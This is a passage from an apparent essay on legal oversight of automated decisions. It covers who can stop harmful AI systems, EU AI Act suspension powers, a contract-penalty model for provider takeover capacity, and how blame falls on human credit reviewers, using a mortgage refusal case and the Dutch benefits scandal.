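For an AI system, Perez asks what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Two language models from different companies used these questions to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element in economic and social harms, such as biased risk scores, was mostly legal authority. In physical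 harms and incidents involving AI agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system.

This fits the mortgage case well. The bank could easily have paused its automatic refusals, but nobody outside the bank could have made it do so within two weeks. The percentages deserve some caution, because the incidents come from a public database that over-represents harms somebody noticed and reported. They also depend on language models' judgements of what might have been possible in each incident, often based on a short account.

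Perez examined forty AI laws and policies and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart. Perez also criticises the AI Act for not specifying who may order a suspension. This criticism seems too harsh, since Article 79 lets a market surveillance authority order corrective action, withdrawal or a recall. The authority can set a deadline of up to 15 working days, which is far too slow for a single applicant.

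The proposed reforms include a duty to ensure that systems can be stopped at several points, emergency powers for public authorities, and measures to contain and repair harm when an attempt to stop a system fails. Measures to contain and repair harm would do the most for people like the home buyer. An injunction against the scoring system would help them only if it also ordered the bank to reopen recent cases.

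### Can a contract penalty keep oversight effective?

A bank that buys scoring software can't easily tell whether the provider's staff could take over when the software fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that the provider could demonstrate this ability by promising to pay a large sum if its staff can't take over. The paper's "penalty" is this contract clause, not a fine under Article 99.

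Let v be the customer's loss and θ the probability that the customer can prove the failure. To cover the loss on average, the promised payment L must be at least v/θ. If the loss is €10,000 and customers can prove 60% of failures, L must be about €16,700. The provider must also be able to afford L, and a court must be willing to enforce it. If courts enforce at most m times the actual loss, the promise works only if

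1/θ ≤ m.

If 60% of failures can be proved (θ = 60%), a court must award at least 1.67 times the actual loss (m ≥ 1.67) for the promise to work. If the court never awards more than the actual loss (m = 1), the promise is useless unless every failure can be proved.

The paper then lets m depend on the market. English courts can enforce more than the actual loss if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Keeping capable people in reserve might be one, but only if customers can use such promises to tell good providers from bad ones. If courts enforce only the actual loss, no such market develops, and the courts never see an interest to protect. The restrictive rule can therefore sustain itself. In the paper's figures for England, the outcome depends on whether companies expect courts to enforce more or less than 1.77 times the loss.

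A computer has checked part of the proof, but this doesn't show that the assumptions are realistic. The figures are calibrated rather than estimated from data, and the paper acknowledges that no court is known to have recognised such an interest. The author runs a compliance firm. The main drawback for a refused applicant is that the provider would pay the bank rather than the applicant.

The arithmetic is still useful for Article 82 of the GDPR, which also limits payment to the actual loss. Suppose a bank's late reviews cost 100 people €9,000 each, and ten of them prove it. The bank pays €90,000 for €900,000 of harm. If faster reviews would cost it €300,000, it saves money by keeping its reviews slow. Fines could change that, and so could collective claims in which a consumer group proves the same error for everyone.

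### Blaming the reviewer

After a wrong refusal, someone will ask why the reviewer didn't stop it. Suppose a credit officer had six minutes to review the home buyer's file, and the file didn't show the debtor's date of birth. The officer confirmed the refusal and could hardly have done otherwise.

The applicant would normally claim against the bank. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) discusses a Court of Justice ruling that a company can't escape liability under Article 82 of the GDPR just by blaming an employee's mistake. The AI Act likewise places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer.

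The officer can still face a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal by the bank. National employment law determines how much of its losses an employer can recover from an employee. German courts, for example, generally don't make employees pay for losses caused by slight negligence, but they may for gross negligence. The AI Act has no counterpart to the Platform Work Directive's protection for staff who override decisions.

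The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, an operator with little control can absorb the blame and so protect the organisation and its technology. A signature on each refusal makes it easier to blame the officer, because it suggests that the officer made a real choice.

But reviewers shouldn't be immune. An officer who saw two different dates of birth and confirmed the refusal anyway bears some responsibility. The bank's records can help distinguish the two situations if they show what was on the screen, how many files the officer had that day, and whether the officer had warned anyone about the workload. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to give overseers the necessary authority and support, so an officer who lacked them could point to the bank's own breach.

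In the Dutch scandal, the tax authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards the parents in the 2014 investigation and should compensate them. She had no power to correct the error herself, and the managers with that power did not act on her advice for more than two years.
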